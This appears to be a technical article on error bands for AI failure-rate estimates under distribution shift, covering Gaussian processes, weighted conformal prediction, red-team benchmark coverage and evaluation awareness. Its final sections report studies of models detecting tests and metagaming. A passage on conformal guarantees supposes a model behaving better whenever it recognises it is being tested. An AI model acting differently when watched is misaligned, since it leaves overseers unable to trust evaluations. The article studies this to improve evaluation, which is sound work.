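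ProEval predicts a failure score for every prompt in the benchmark and averages the predictions. The variance of that average is the mean covariance over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. It includes pairs because errors on similar prompts tend to go in the same direction and so do not cancel out. At each step, ProEval picks the prompt that would reduce this variance most. Since the variance does not depend on the test results, ProEval can choose a whole batch of prompts in advance.

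Huang and colleagues compared kernels on nine benchmarks, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of the prompts in each. Four of the benchmarks concerned safety. In those, the model rated content, and it failed when it disagreed with human raters. A kernel based on unmodified text embeddings estimated the failure rate more accurately than random sampling on only two of the nine benchmarks, while a kernel based on other models' scores on the same prompts did so on all nine. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, the error was 12.5 percentage points with embeddings, 6.4 with random sampling and 0.2 with the other models' scores.

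The successful kernel treats two prompts as close if models tend to fail both or pass both, whatever the prompts are about. This is a much better measure of distance for this purpose, but it requires scores from other models on the same prompts, which an evaluator doesn't have for new kinds of use. Embeddings may still help there. In a trial that used no earlier results on the benchmark being tested, the embedding kernel beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks.

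A new model may also behave unlike its predecessors, and using badly matched models to build the kernel raised the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their pattern of failures on other benchmarks and gives no estimate if the target's group contains fewer than three models. Few error bands come with a rule for withholding them. ProEval's rule might apply to a frontier model with new abilities.

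ProEval also makes a compromise by treating each pass-or-fail test result as a number with normally distributed noise, which keeps the calculation exact. For failure rates near zero, the symmetrical normal band can extend below zero. Huang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process designed for yes-or-no outcomes, but it often did worse at estimating the failure rate.

### Why distances between prompts lose meaning

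A text embedding can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the squared distance between two embeddings is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, high and low ones largely cancel out, so all pairs of embeddings end up about equally far apart. For points drawn from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is 52% of its average in 2 dimensions, 18% in 16 and 2% in 1,000.

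A kernel that depends on distance then barely distinguishes near prompts from far ones. If the length scale is much shorter than the typical distance, nearly every new prompt gets the full prior band. If it equals the typical distance, nearly every pair of prompts has a covariance of about 0.6 times the prior variance. The dissimilarity index has the same problem, since the nearest tested prompt is hardly closer than the average one.

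Real embeddings are less extreme because their dimensions are correlated. Evaluators can also compress them, as Huang and colleagues did for some experiments, using principal component analysis to reduce embeddings to 16 dimensions. This method keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most, so it might well preserve topic and length but discard whatever separates a refused request from an answered one.

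### Small changes that flip the response

The squared-exponential kernel assumes that the value changes very smoothly between inputs. A harmful request and its past-tense version are a counterexample, because the two prompts are similar but a model may refuse the first and answer the second. If the test includes many such pairs, refitting will shorten the length scale or raise the noise level, which will widen the band around other prompts. If it includes none, the band will remain narrow around every refused request.

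Failures also tend to cluster among similar prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ran 5,694 harmful or risky prompts five times each on two small models, then 150 times each. Of the prompts with no failure in the first five runs, 16.0% failed at least once in the 150 runs with Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.8% with Gemma 3n E4B. Among the 10% most similar to prompts known to fail, these rates were 2.40 and 1.68 times as high.

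For Qwen, that means about 38% of the prompts closest to known failures also failed at least once in 150 attempts, and about 62% did not. Embedding distance therefore gives some information about safety, but not enough to justify a narrow error band around an untested prompt.

### Changes of regime

In *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), Rasmussen and Williams call a kernel stationary if it depends only on the difference between two inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is stationary, so a length scale estimated from everyday chat applies unchanged to agentic tasks. If the model's behaviour is steady in chat and erratic when it uses tools, the error bands for tool use will be too narrow. *Gaussian Process Regression* lists stationarity and the amount of computation required as the two serious problems with Gaussian processes in practice.

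A learned kernel can relax this assumption. For instance, ProEval can adjust its embeddings so that distances better match past results. It beat random sampling on four of the nine benchmarks with adjusted embeddings, and on two without them. The adjustment still reflects only the prompts and models in those past results.

Another option is to add a trend, so that predictions far from the data return to the trend instead of a constant. If the slope is uncertain, the band also keeps widening with distance. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a remaining standard deviation of 0.5 per unit in the slope, the standard deviation 10 units out is √(1 + 25) = 5.1, where a stationary kernel would give 1. Adding a trend is more realistic for capabilities that grow from one model to the next, provided the trend has the right shape.

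Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) show how extrapolating a trend can go wrong, although they did not use a Gaussian process. To forecast benchmark scores, they used a straight line to predict a rating based on users' votes from a model's release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that rating. When they repeatedly fitted the method to older models and predicted newer ones, the typical error for the leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. They warn that their forecasts may be too conservative because the method doesn't account for developers having recently begun to give models much more computation to use when answering. A backtest on models from before such a change cannot measure the error the change will cause.

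Heavier-tailed distributions make large surprises more probable. When the prior variance is estimated from n results, the correct predictive distribution is a Student-t with n degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. This makes a 95% band 18% wider with 8 tests but only about 0.1% wider with 1,000, even if all 1,000 were ordinary chat prompts and the deployment consists of agentic tasks. An evaluator could choose much heavier tails for untested kinds of use, but the tests would provide no evidence about how heavy they should be.

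## Weighted conformal prediction: from airfoil data to language model questions

A Gaussian process requires the analyst to assume a kernel and a normal distribution, which together determine its error band. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The analyst takes any predictive model, records its errors on cases held out of training, and makes the interval wide enough to contain a chosen share of those errors. A poor model produces wide intervals, but they still contain the true value at the chosen rate.

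Standard conformal prediction works only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which is rarely true once an AI model is in general use. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to cases where the mix of inputs changes. It weights the held-out errors by density ratios, much as an evaluator reweights test failures.

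### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and set aside n other cases, called the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the prediction fits the true outcome. For numerical outcomes this is usually the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target interval coverage.
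4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that score.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 units, every interval extends 4 units on either side of the prediction. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest.

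The formal condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The new case's error is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite when it calculates the rank. With only eight calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank would be nine, which is the infinite error, so the interval has no limits.

For a multiple-choice question, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model gives to an answer. The analyst sets a threshold using the scores of the correct answers in the calibration set. The prediction set for a new question contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

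### Adding density ratios

In ordinary conformal prediction, each of the n calibration errors and the infinite error has a weight of 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues replace these equal weights. If w(x) is the density ratio of an input x, then for a new input x:

weight of calibration error i = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

weight at infinity = w(x) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

The analyst adds up the errors' weights, from the smallest error to the largest, until the total reaches 90%. The error at that point sets the width of the interval. Errors on inputs that are common in deployment now count for more. The 90% guarantee holds exactly if covariate shift holds, the density ratios are correct and there is no support gap.

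In practice the analyst has to estimate the density ratios, and one way is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the odds, p/(1 − p), serve as the density ratio, so a probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. The odds also depend on the number of training inputs of each kind, but this multiplies every ratio by the same constant, which cancels out in the weights. The classifier needs deployment inputs but not their outcomes. This suits AI developers, who have plenty of user prompts but no grades for most of the responses.

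### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Each measurement came with five variables, such as the frequency of the sound and the speed of the air. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated the intervals on another quarter and tested them on the rest. To create a covariate shift, they resampled the test data so that low frequencies and high values of one other variable became more common.

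| Test data | Weights | Average interval coverage (target: 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted mix | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted mix | True density ratios | 90.8% |
| Shifted mix | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted mix | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The shift raised the share of missed values from about 10% to about 18%, and weighting fully corrected the increase. The estimated ratios did as well as the true ones, but conditions were unusually good. The data had only five variables, the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, and resampling left the relationship between inputs and noise unchanged.

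Even here, in about 2% of cases, the random forest estimated a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data. This made the density ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some intervals based on the random forest were also much longer than those based on logistic regression.

Interval coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without. Tibshirani and colleagues explain this by the effective sample size, for which they use a common rule of thumb:

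effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of cases. Running the unweighted method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size, gave almost the same variation, which supports the explanation. In the opening example of 1,000 test prompts, 900 have a weight of 0.44 and 100 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 900 and their squares to 2,678, so the effective sample size is 900² / 2,678, or about 302.

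### When the interval becomes infinite

Suppose an analyst has 99 calibration cases, each with a density ratio of 1, and wants 90% intervals. The table shows what happens as new inputs become more typical of deployment and less typical of the test.

| Density ratio of the new input | Weight at infinity | Error that sets the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest of 99 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest |
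| 10 | 9.2% | The largest |
| 11 | 10.0% | The largest |
| 12 | 10.8% | None, so the interval is infinite |

A 90% interval becomes infinite when the weight at infinity exceeds 10%, because the finite errors can then no longer supply 90% of the weight. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and a new input with density ratio w, this happens when w / (99 + w) > 0.1, or w > 11. In general, the limit on w for a 90% interval is a ninth of the calibration cases' total weight. The limit rises to 111 with 999 cases of weight 1, and falls to 5.2 with 99 cases and a 95% target.

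An infinite interval is a reasonable result because the calibration set contains too little evidence about inputs of this kind. A Gaussian process would return to its prior band there, which could look reassuringly narrow. More calibration data helps only if the density ratio is finite, so it would not help with the untested agentic tasks.

### Weighting on language model questions

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley and the insurer Munich Re, tried to make weighting work for prompts. They presented their method, DS-CP, in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

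They argue that nobody can reliably estimate density ratios from raw text because it has too many dimensions. Embeddings help, but the ones they used still have 384 dimensions. When the calibration and deployment prompts are about very different subjects, a new prompt can have a density ratio far above that of any calibration prompt. Too much weight then sits at infinity, and the prediction set contains every possible answer, so it always includes the right one but is useless.

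DS-CP therefore replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt. In the example with 99 calibration cases, a new input would have a weight of 1 whatever its density ratio, and the interval would stay finite. The threshold is also the same for every prompt in a deployment batch, so the analyst calculates it only once.

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on questions from the MMLU benchmark, sorted into 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Each question had six possible answers, and the target coverage was 90%. They used 16 open models from families such as Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B. These models are several generations old, so the effects may differ in size on current ones.

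With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs of subjects where interval coverage was well below 90%, and several models fell below 90% in more than half the pairs. DS-CP raised median interval coverage for all 16 models and left far fewer pairs well below the target. It also made the prediction sets larger, though Lin and colleagues describe the increase as modest. Results were similar with three embedding models, three kinds of classifier and a different score. Multiplying the cap by less than 1 risked missing the target, while a multiplier above 1 mainly made the sets larger.

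Lin and colleagues also asked whether DS-CP adapts to the shift or simply enlarges every set. Interval coverage improved most where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst, and changed little where it was already adequate. They take this as strong evidence that the method adapts. However, enlarging every set equally could produce some of the same pattern, because coverage has more room to improve where the sets miss many correct answers. Comparing DS-CP with ordinary sets enlarged to the same average size would be a better test.

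The cap also discards information about distance. If every calibration weight is multiplied by the same number, the cap changes in proportion and the prediction sets stay the same. If the calibration prompts are all equally unlike the deployment prompts, they all have the same low weight, and DS-CP gives exactly the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction. Lin and colleagues write that uniformly low weights make the method more conservative, but with the cap they recommend, only uneven weights can do that. An evaluator who wants to know how far deployment lies from the test should therefore also look at the uncapped density ratios.

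### A guarantee with an unknown term

The theorem behind DS-CP promises less than 90%. It says that interval coverage is at least

90% − expected sum of πᵢ · TVᵢ

Here πᵢ is calibration prompt i's share of the total weight. TVᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if prompt i's score were swapped with the new prompt's. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

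The guarantee is 88% if the subtracted term is 0.02 and 60% if it is 0.3. To find out how large the term is, an evaluator would have to compare scores from testing with scores from deployment, and scoring a deployment prompt requires its correct answer.

Under further assumptions, Lin and colleagues bound the term by 2L times the weighted average distance between the calibration embeddings and the new embedding. L is the fastest rate at which the distribution of scores can change with distance. If the average distance is 0.1 and L is 0.5, the guarantee falls by 10 points, from 90% to 80%. If L is 5 at the same distance, the reduction is 100 points, which leaves no guarantee.

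L has much the same role as the length scale of a Gaussian process and is just as hard to choose. It would have to be large to allow for pairs such as a harmful request and its past-tense version. The theorem is still useful because it shows that prompts from testing and deployment can look very different as long as the scores behave similarly.

### Fixed weights for data that drifts

DS-CP builds on a method from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, which doesn't require covariate shift. The analyst chooses the weights in advance, usually giving more weight to recent cases, and the new case always has a weight of 1. The loss of interval coverage is then at most

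sum of wᵢ · TVᵢ / (1 + sum of wᵢ)

where each wᵢ is between 0 and 1. When the cases are independent, TVᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between case i's distribution and the new case's.

Suppose half of 200 calibration cases are old, with a distance of 0.2 from today's distribution, and half are recent, with a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 21 points, so a nominal 90% interval guarantees only 69% coverage. If the analyst reduces the weight of each old case from 1 to 0.1, the bound falls to about 5 points and the guarantee rises to 85%. In practice, nobody knows these distances, so the formula is mostly useful for showing which weights are sensible. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also suggests giving more weight to recent data.

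Barber and colleagues tried this on records of Australian electricity use, where the interval coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long stretch. The weighted version stayed close to the target. Another advantage of fixed weights over density ratios is that they keep the full guarantee if there is no shift, whereas badly estimated density ratios can weaken it. But fixed weights work best when recent cases resemble the next one, and the launch of a new model can suddenly end that resemblance.

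### Preparing for a stated amount of shift

An analyst who can't say how deployment will differ from the original data may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the difference. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that keep nearly the promised interval coverage for any distribution within a chosen distance of the original. They also propose ways to estimate how much shift to expect.

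If shift is measured by total variation distance, a shift of 0.05 can lower interval coverage by at most 5 percentage points, so an analyst who wants 90% coverage after the shift should aim for 95% before it. At a shift of 0.1, the analyst has to aim for 100%, and the interval becomes infinite unless the outcomes are bounded. In the opening example, chat drops from 90% of prompts to 40%, so the distance is at least 0.5. A worst-case method of this kind would therefore give no useful interval, even though reweighting can easily correct for the change from chat to coding.

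*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) addresses this waste by using density ratios to correct for the new mix of inputs and keeping the worst-case allowance only for changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. This suits AI evaluation because a developer can often observe the mix of prompts in deployment, but not whether the model responds to them as it did in the test. The developer still has to choose the allowance, and test results alone provide no basis for that choice.

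*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) replaces the allowance with an assumption about order. The probability of an outcome can change between the two settings, but ranking the inputs by that probability must give the same order in both. For instance, smokers may have a different risk of a disease in another country, as long as their risk is still higher than that of non-smokers. A model that behaved somewhat better in every test because it recognised it was being tested could satisfy this assumption, provided the riskiest prompts stayed the riskiest. The method needs some deployment cases with known outcomes, so an evaluator could not use it before release without a substitute for those cases.

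### Avoiding the full density ratio

Weighted conformal prediction needs a density ratio, r(x), for every input, which is hard to estimate for images and text. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to estimate it by fitting a function h(x) that gives a separate threshold for each input. The method penalises h(x) for differing from a scaled version of r(x).

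At first this seems to require knowing r(x). The squared difference between h and r, averaged over the evaluation distribution, is

average of h² − 2 · average of h·r + average of r²

The last part does not depend on h, so the method can ignore it. The middle part contains r, but the average of h·r in evaluation equals the average of h in deployment, by the same identity that corrects a test failure rate for a changed mix. Analysts can calculate the deployment average directly from deployment inputs, without estimating r for any of them.

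Joshi and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. Lighting and cell shape vary between experiments, so the researchers held out each experiment in turn for testing and calibrated on the other 13.

| Method | Average deviation from 90% interval coverage |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues' method | 1.56 points |
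| Density ratios combined with a second correction | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
| Robust sets of Cauchois and colleagues | 5.25 points |
| Split conformal prediction | 5.36 points |

Here weighting removed a quarter of the error, far less than in the airfoil experiment. Joshi and colleagues' method removed about 70%, with prediction sets of similar size. The measure also counts coverage above 90% as error, which penalizes the robust sets because they are deliberately cautious.

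The improvement depends on whether the chosen family of functions can approximate the density ratio, and the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse. The method also can't correct for a support gap, because the averages in the two distributions then no longer match as the derivation requires.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can reach its target for practically any data, exchangeable or not. However, the analyst has to know the joint probability density of the data and sum it over every possible ordering, and 100 cases have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. The calculation becomes practical when an AI system causes the shift itself by choosing which data to collect next, because the selection probabilities are then known. Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated protein design.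 AI developers have no such record of why users choose their prompts.

### Detecting a shift after release

Once a system is in use, operators can watch for changes and adjust. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies this for four safety classifiers (models that rate prompts as harmful or harmless), including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

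Leong's monitor compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from a reference period. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions passes a threshold. Each of 800 simulated runs began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change raised no alarm. The remaining runs had false alarms. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

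When Leong gave one classifier a more realistic mix of harmless chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator would therefore need to set the threshold using traffic as varied as real traffic. A gradual change is also easy to miss. In a simulation, the monitor reliably detected a new kind of traffic only when it made up at least 20% of the total. A method that accumulates small deviations over time could detect a 4% share, but it took over 900 prompts.

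After an alarm, Leong's system estimates density ratios and switches to weighted conformal prediction. For three of the four classifiers, this failed without warning. The model that estimates the ratios could separate old and new embeddings perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt the lowest weight allowed, 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they did not correct for the shift. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which looks ideal, because the formula measures only how even the weights are. A high value can mean either that there is no shift or that the shift is too large for the estimate to work.

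Part of the separation was due to overfitting. Leong randomly split one classifier's embeddings of harmless prompts into two groups, so there was no systematic difference between them. The estimating model still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but did no better than chance on others. With 768 dimensions and only 500 prompts, it could memorise which group each prompt belonged to. Checking accuracy on held-out prompts is therefore a sensible precaution when estimating density ratios from embeddings.

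Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions largely fixed the problem for one kind of shift, the arrival of known jailbreaks. Interval coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models.

The test behind these gains does not isolate covariate shift, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the outcomes changed along with the inputs. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. A set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" is always correct, so some of the improvement may have come from sets that did not choose between the two.

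Other online methods widen their intervals after too many misses and narrow them after too few. Prinster and colleagues call these adaptive methods and point out that their guarantees are most meaningful in the long run, rather than for the next prediction. These methods also require labels showing whether each prediction was right, soon after it is made. Leong notes that such labels usually don't arrive in real time in safety systems.

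### Averages and individuals

All these guarantees hold only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Similarly, if agentic tasks made up 10% of use, 90% intervals could miss on all of them, provided they never missed elsewhere.

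A 90% guarantee for each individual input would be better. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, at least for continuous inputs, where the same input almost never occurs twice. Any method that offers such a guarantee for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite average length, because outcomes might change abruptly at exactly the input in question, and data from other inputs can't rule that out.

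Barber and colleagues then looked at a weaker goal, a coverage guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve it is to raise the overall coverage target. If all the misses fell on a group of share δ, that group's miss rate would be the overall rate divided by δ, so aiming for 99.5% overall is enough to guarantee 95% for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so the intervals have to be very wide.

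For AI systems, dangerous uses may make up much less than 10% of all use. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every group that makes up 0.1% of use would require 99.99% coverage overall. Even without distribution shift, an evaluator would need at least 9,999 calibration cases to get finite intervals.

One solution is to name the groups in advance or limit how complicated they can be. Barber and colleagues consider groups of patients who are similar by some measure of distance, and give a modified version of split conformal prediction that works for such groups. Another is to assume more about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that gives an approximate guarantee if the scores are assumed to follow a mixture distribution. An AI evaluator could ask for separate guarantees for coding, medical questions and each major language, but would need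 enough test cases in every category, and categories nobody thought of would have no such guarantee.

### What a prediction set certifies about safety

Suppose DS-CP returns the set {B, D} for a medical question. If the assumptions hold, sets made this way contain the correct answer about 90% of the time. A user can't tell from this whether the model will choose the correct answer or include dangerous advice in its explanation. Lin and colleagues say that extending the method to open-ended text would require new scores and new ways of testing it.

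A safety evaluator might instead predict a harm rating between 0 and 10 for each response. The interval would then cover the rating the same grader would give, including the grader's mistakes. If the scale records violent content but not false medical advice, a model could start giving lethal medical advice without affecting interval coverage. Privacy violations and harm that builds up over many conversations would also go unnoticed unless the rating included them.

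*JAWS* describes a user who sets the largest acceptable error and asks how likely the prediction's error is to exceed it, which reverses the usual procedure of setting a probability and computing an interval. In its example, a radiation dose has to be within about 10% of the optimum. A 90% interval may be wider than that and so give no assurance, but a doctor can act on the probability of staying within the limit. Evaluators could similarly estimate the chance that a harm rating exceeds 7, although they would need reliable density ratios for this too.

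Rare failures are also a problem, even when the score records the right harm. If a model fails on 1.4% of prompts, a prediction set that contains only "no failure" is correct for 98.6% of them. An analyst who asks for 90% coverage could get this set for every prompt, which would satisfy the guarantee but miss every failure. Ruling this out requires a target above 98.6%. A target of 99.9%, for instance, would require at least 999 calibration cases, and more if reweighting lowers the effective sample size.

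Another solution is to set a separate target for each outcome, as Wang and Qiao do. The sets would then have to include "failure" for at least 90% of the prompts on which the model fails. But only the failures in the calibration data can be used to set the threshold for this target. With 14 failures, the threshold is the most extreme of their scores, so a single unusual failure could determine it. With fewer than nine, the method would have to include "failure" in the set for every prompt.

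## Red-team benchmarks compared with real chat traffic

Density ratios are hard to estimate for text, so a simpler check is to measure how much a set of test prompts differs from a set of real ones. In July 2026, Kaur did this for AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely used benchmarks for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. Both consist of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations.

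### Similarity between pairs of prompts

Kaur turned each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways. TF-IDF, the older method, counts the words in a prompt and gives less weight to words that are common across prompts, such as "the". The other method uses a small neural network to produce an embedding of 384 numbers per prompt.

Cosine similarity compares two such lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

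The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When the lists are word counts, "write a poem about rain" and "write a poem about war" score 0.8 because they share four of their five words. "Forge a passport" and "make fake travel papers" score 0 because they share no words, though a good embedding would place them close together.

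| Average cosine similarity | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within a benchmark | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

With either method, benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Some of this ratio may only reflect how narrow the benchmarks are. Kaur gives no figure for the average similarity between two real queries. Since real queries range from recipes to code, that average might also be about 0.055, in which case a real query would be as similar to a benchmark prompt as to another real query.

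### Distances between whole sets

Kaur also used two measures that compare whole distributions. One is the Wasserstein distance. If each set of prompts were a pile of earth, this would be the average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other in the most efficient way. For points on a line, it can be calculated by sorting both sets, pairing the points in order and averaging the gaps. The sets 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 7 have gaps of 1, 1 and 4, so their distance is 2.

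Finding the best pairing is much harder in 384 dimensions than on a line. The sliced Wasserstein distance therefore projects all the points onto many random lines, calculates the distance on each line, and averages the results.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no pairing. It uses a kernel, here any suitable measure of similarity between two prompts:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

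If both sets come from the same distribution, MMD² is zero apart from sampling error. The formula includes the similarity of real queries to each other, which the threefold ratio leaves out. With cosine similarity as the kernel and an assumed 0.055 for real queries, MMD² is 0.19 + 0.055 − 0.11 = 0.135. Even if the average similarity between real queries were zero, MMD² would be 0.08, so the benchmarks and the traffic differ whatever the missing figure is.

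Kaur reports that both measures confirm the separation and gives distances of 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the traffic, but doesn't say which measure they come from. Slicing would explain why they are so small. With the cosine kernel, MMD is the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, which is 0.28 to 0.37 here. Projecting a gap of that size onto a random line in 384 dimensions typically leaves about a twentieth of it, or 0.014 to 0.019.

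The distance between the two benchmarks is 0.014 to 0.022, about the same as their distance from ordinary chat. Kaur concludes that they sample a narrow and partly redundant region of harmful prompts. The distances support "narrow" better than "redundant", since redundant benchmarks would be closer together. Measuring the distance between two random halves of the traffic would also help, by showing how large a distance can arise by chance.

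### From distance to error band

If the chance of failure changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance, the failure rates in testing and deployment differ by at most L × W, where W is the full, unsliced Wasserstein distance. W can't be smaller than the distance between the average embeddings, so here it is at least 0.28. With L = 0.1, the error band would extend at least 2.8 percentage points either side of the test result.

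L is hard to choose, as it is for the DS-CP guarantee. If a model refuses a request but answers its past-tense version, and the two are 0.2 apart, L must be at least 5 and the band would cover every possible failure rate. Embedding distance can also exaggerate the uncertainty. For example, requests for a recipe and a spreadsheet formula are far apart, though a model may be harmless on both. Much of the distance that Kaur measured could come from topic differences that have little to do with safety.

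### The missing collection of real attacks

The comparison shows that AdvBench and HarmBench do not represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. Kaur points out that deployment also includes deliberate attacks, some in other languages, in code or disguised as role-play. The benchmarks could be far from everyday chat and still close to these attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

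The usefulness of a benchmark result therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. These prompts are a poor sample of everyday chat, and Kaur's separate results on sample size show that rare failures would be a problem even with a representative sample. Nobody has measured the distance relevant to claims about resistance to attackers. Kaur recommends that developers report the distance to each part of deployment separately. A collection of attacks would also need frequent updates, because attackers change their methods when developers block the old ones.

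### A classifier as the measure of distance

Researchers have also used classifiers to measure the distance between sets of text. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) did this for 24 user simulators, which are language models that play the user. For each simulator, a simple classifier learned to separate 5,000 embeddings of real user behaviour from 5,000 of simulated behaviour. Accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6% across the simulators and correlated strongly with other measures of distance between the distributions.

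With equal numbers of each kind, an accuracy of a implies a total variation distance of at least 2a − 1. The two accuracies therefore imply distances of at least 0.82 and 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. Using the tested model as the classifier, as studies of evaluation awareness do, is more informative because the differences it detects are the ones that could affect its behaviour.

Many of these studies build on *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), which asked models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Frontier models did clearly better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 500 chat transcripts and 37 open models. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like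 than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in the original study.

Much of this ability came from recognising the format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which both tests and real use included benchmark-style and casual formatting. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing.

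### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI used its own production data to test a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues compared the model's ChatGPT conversations with its transcripts from traditional tests and from simulated deployments, in which the model answered prompts from earlier real conversations. The traditional tests covered scheming, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), coding and difficult questions.

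A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for verbalised awareness, where the model explicitly reasons that it is being evaluated, and metagaming, where it reasons about how its work is overseen or graded.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
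| Verbalised awareness | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none found in capability tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates, so the detector's rate was at most 14%.

The gap between 98.9% and 5.38% means that the total variation distance between traditional tests and production is at least 0.935. For simulated deployments, the same calculation gives a lower bound of at most 0.09. The low bound is encouraging, but it does not prove that simulated and real conversations are nearly the same, because a better detector might find differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

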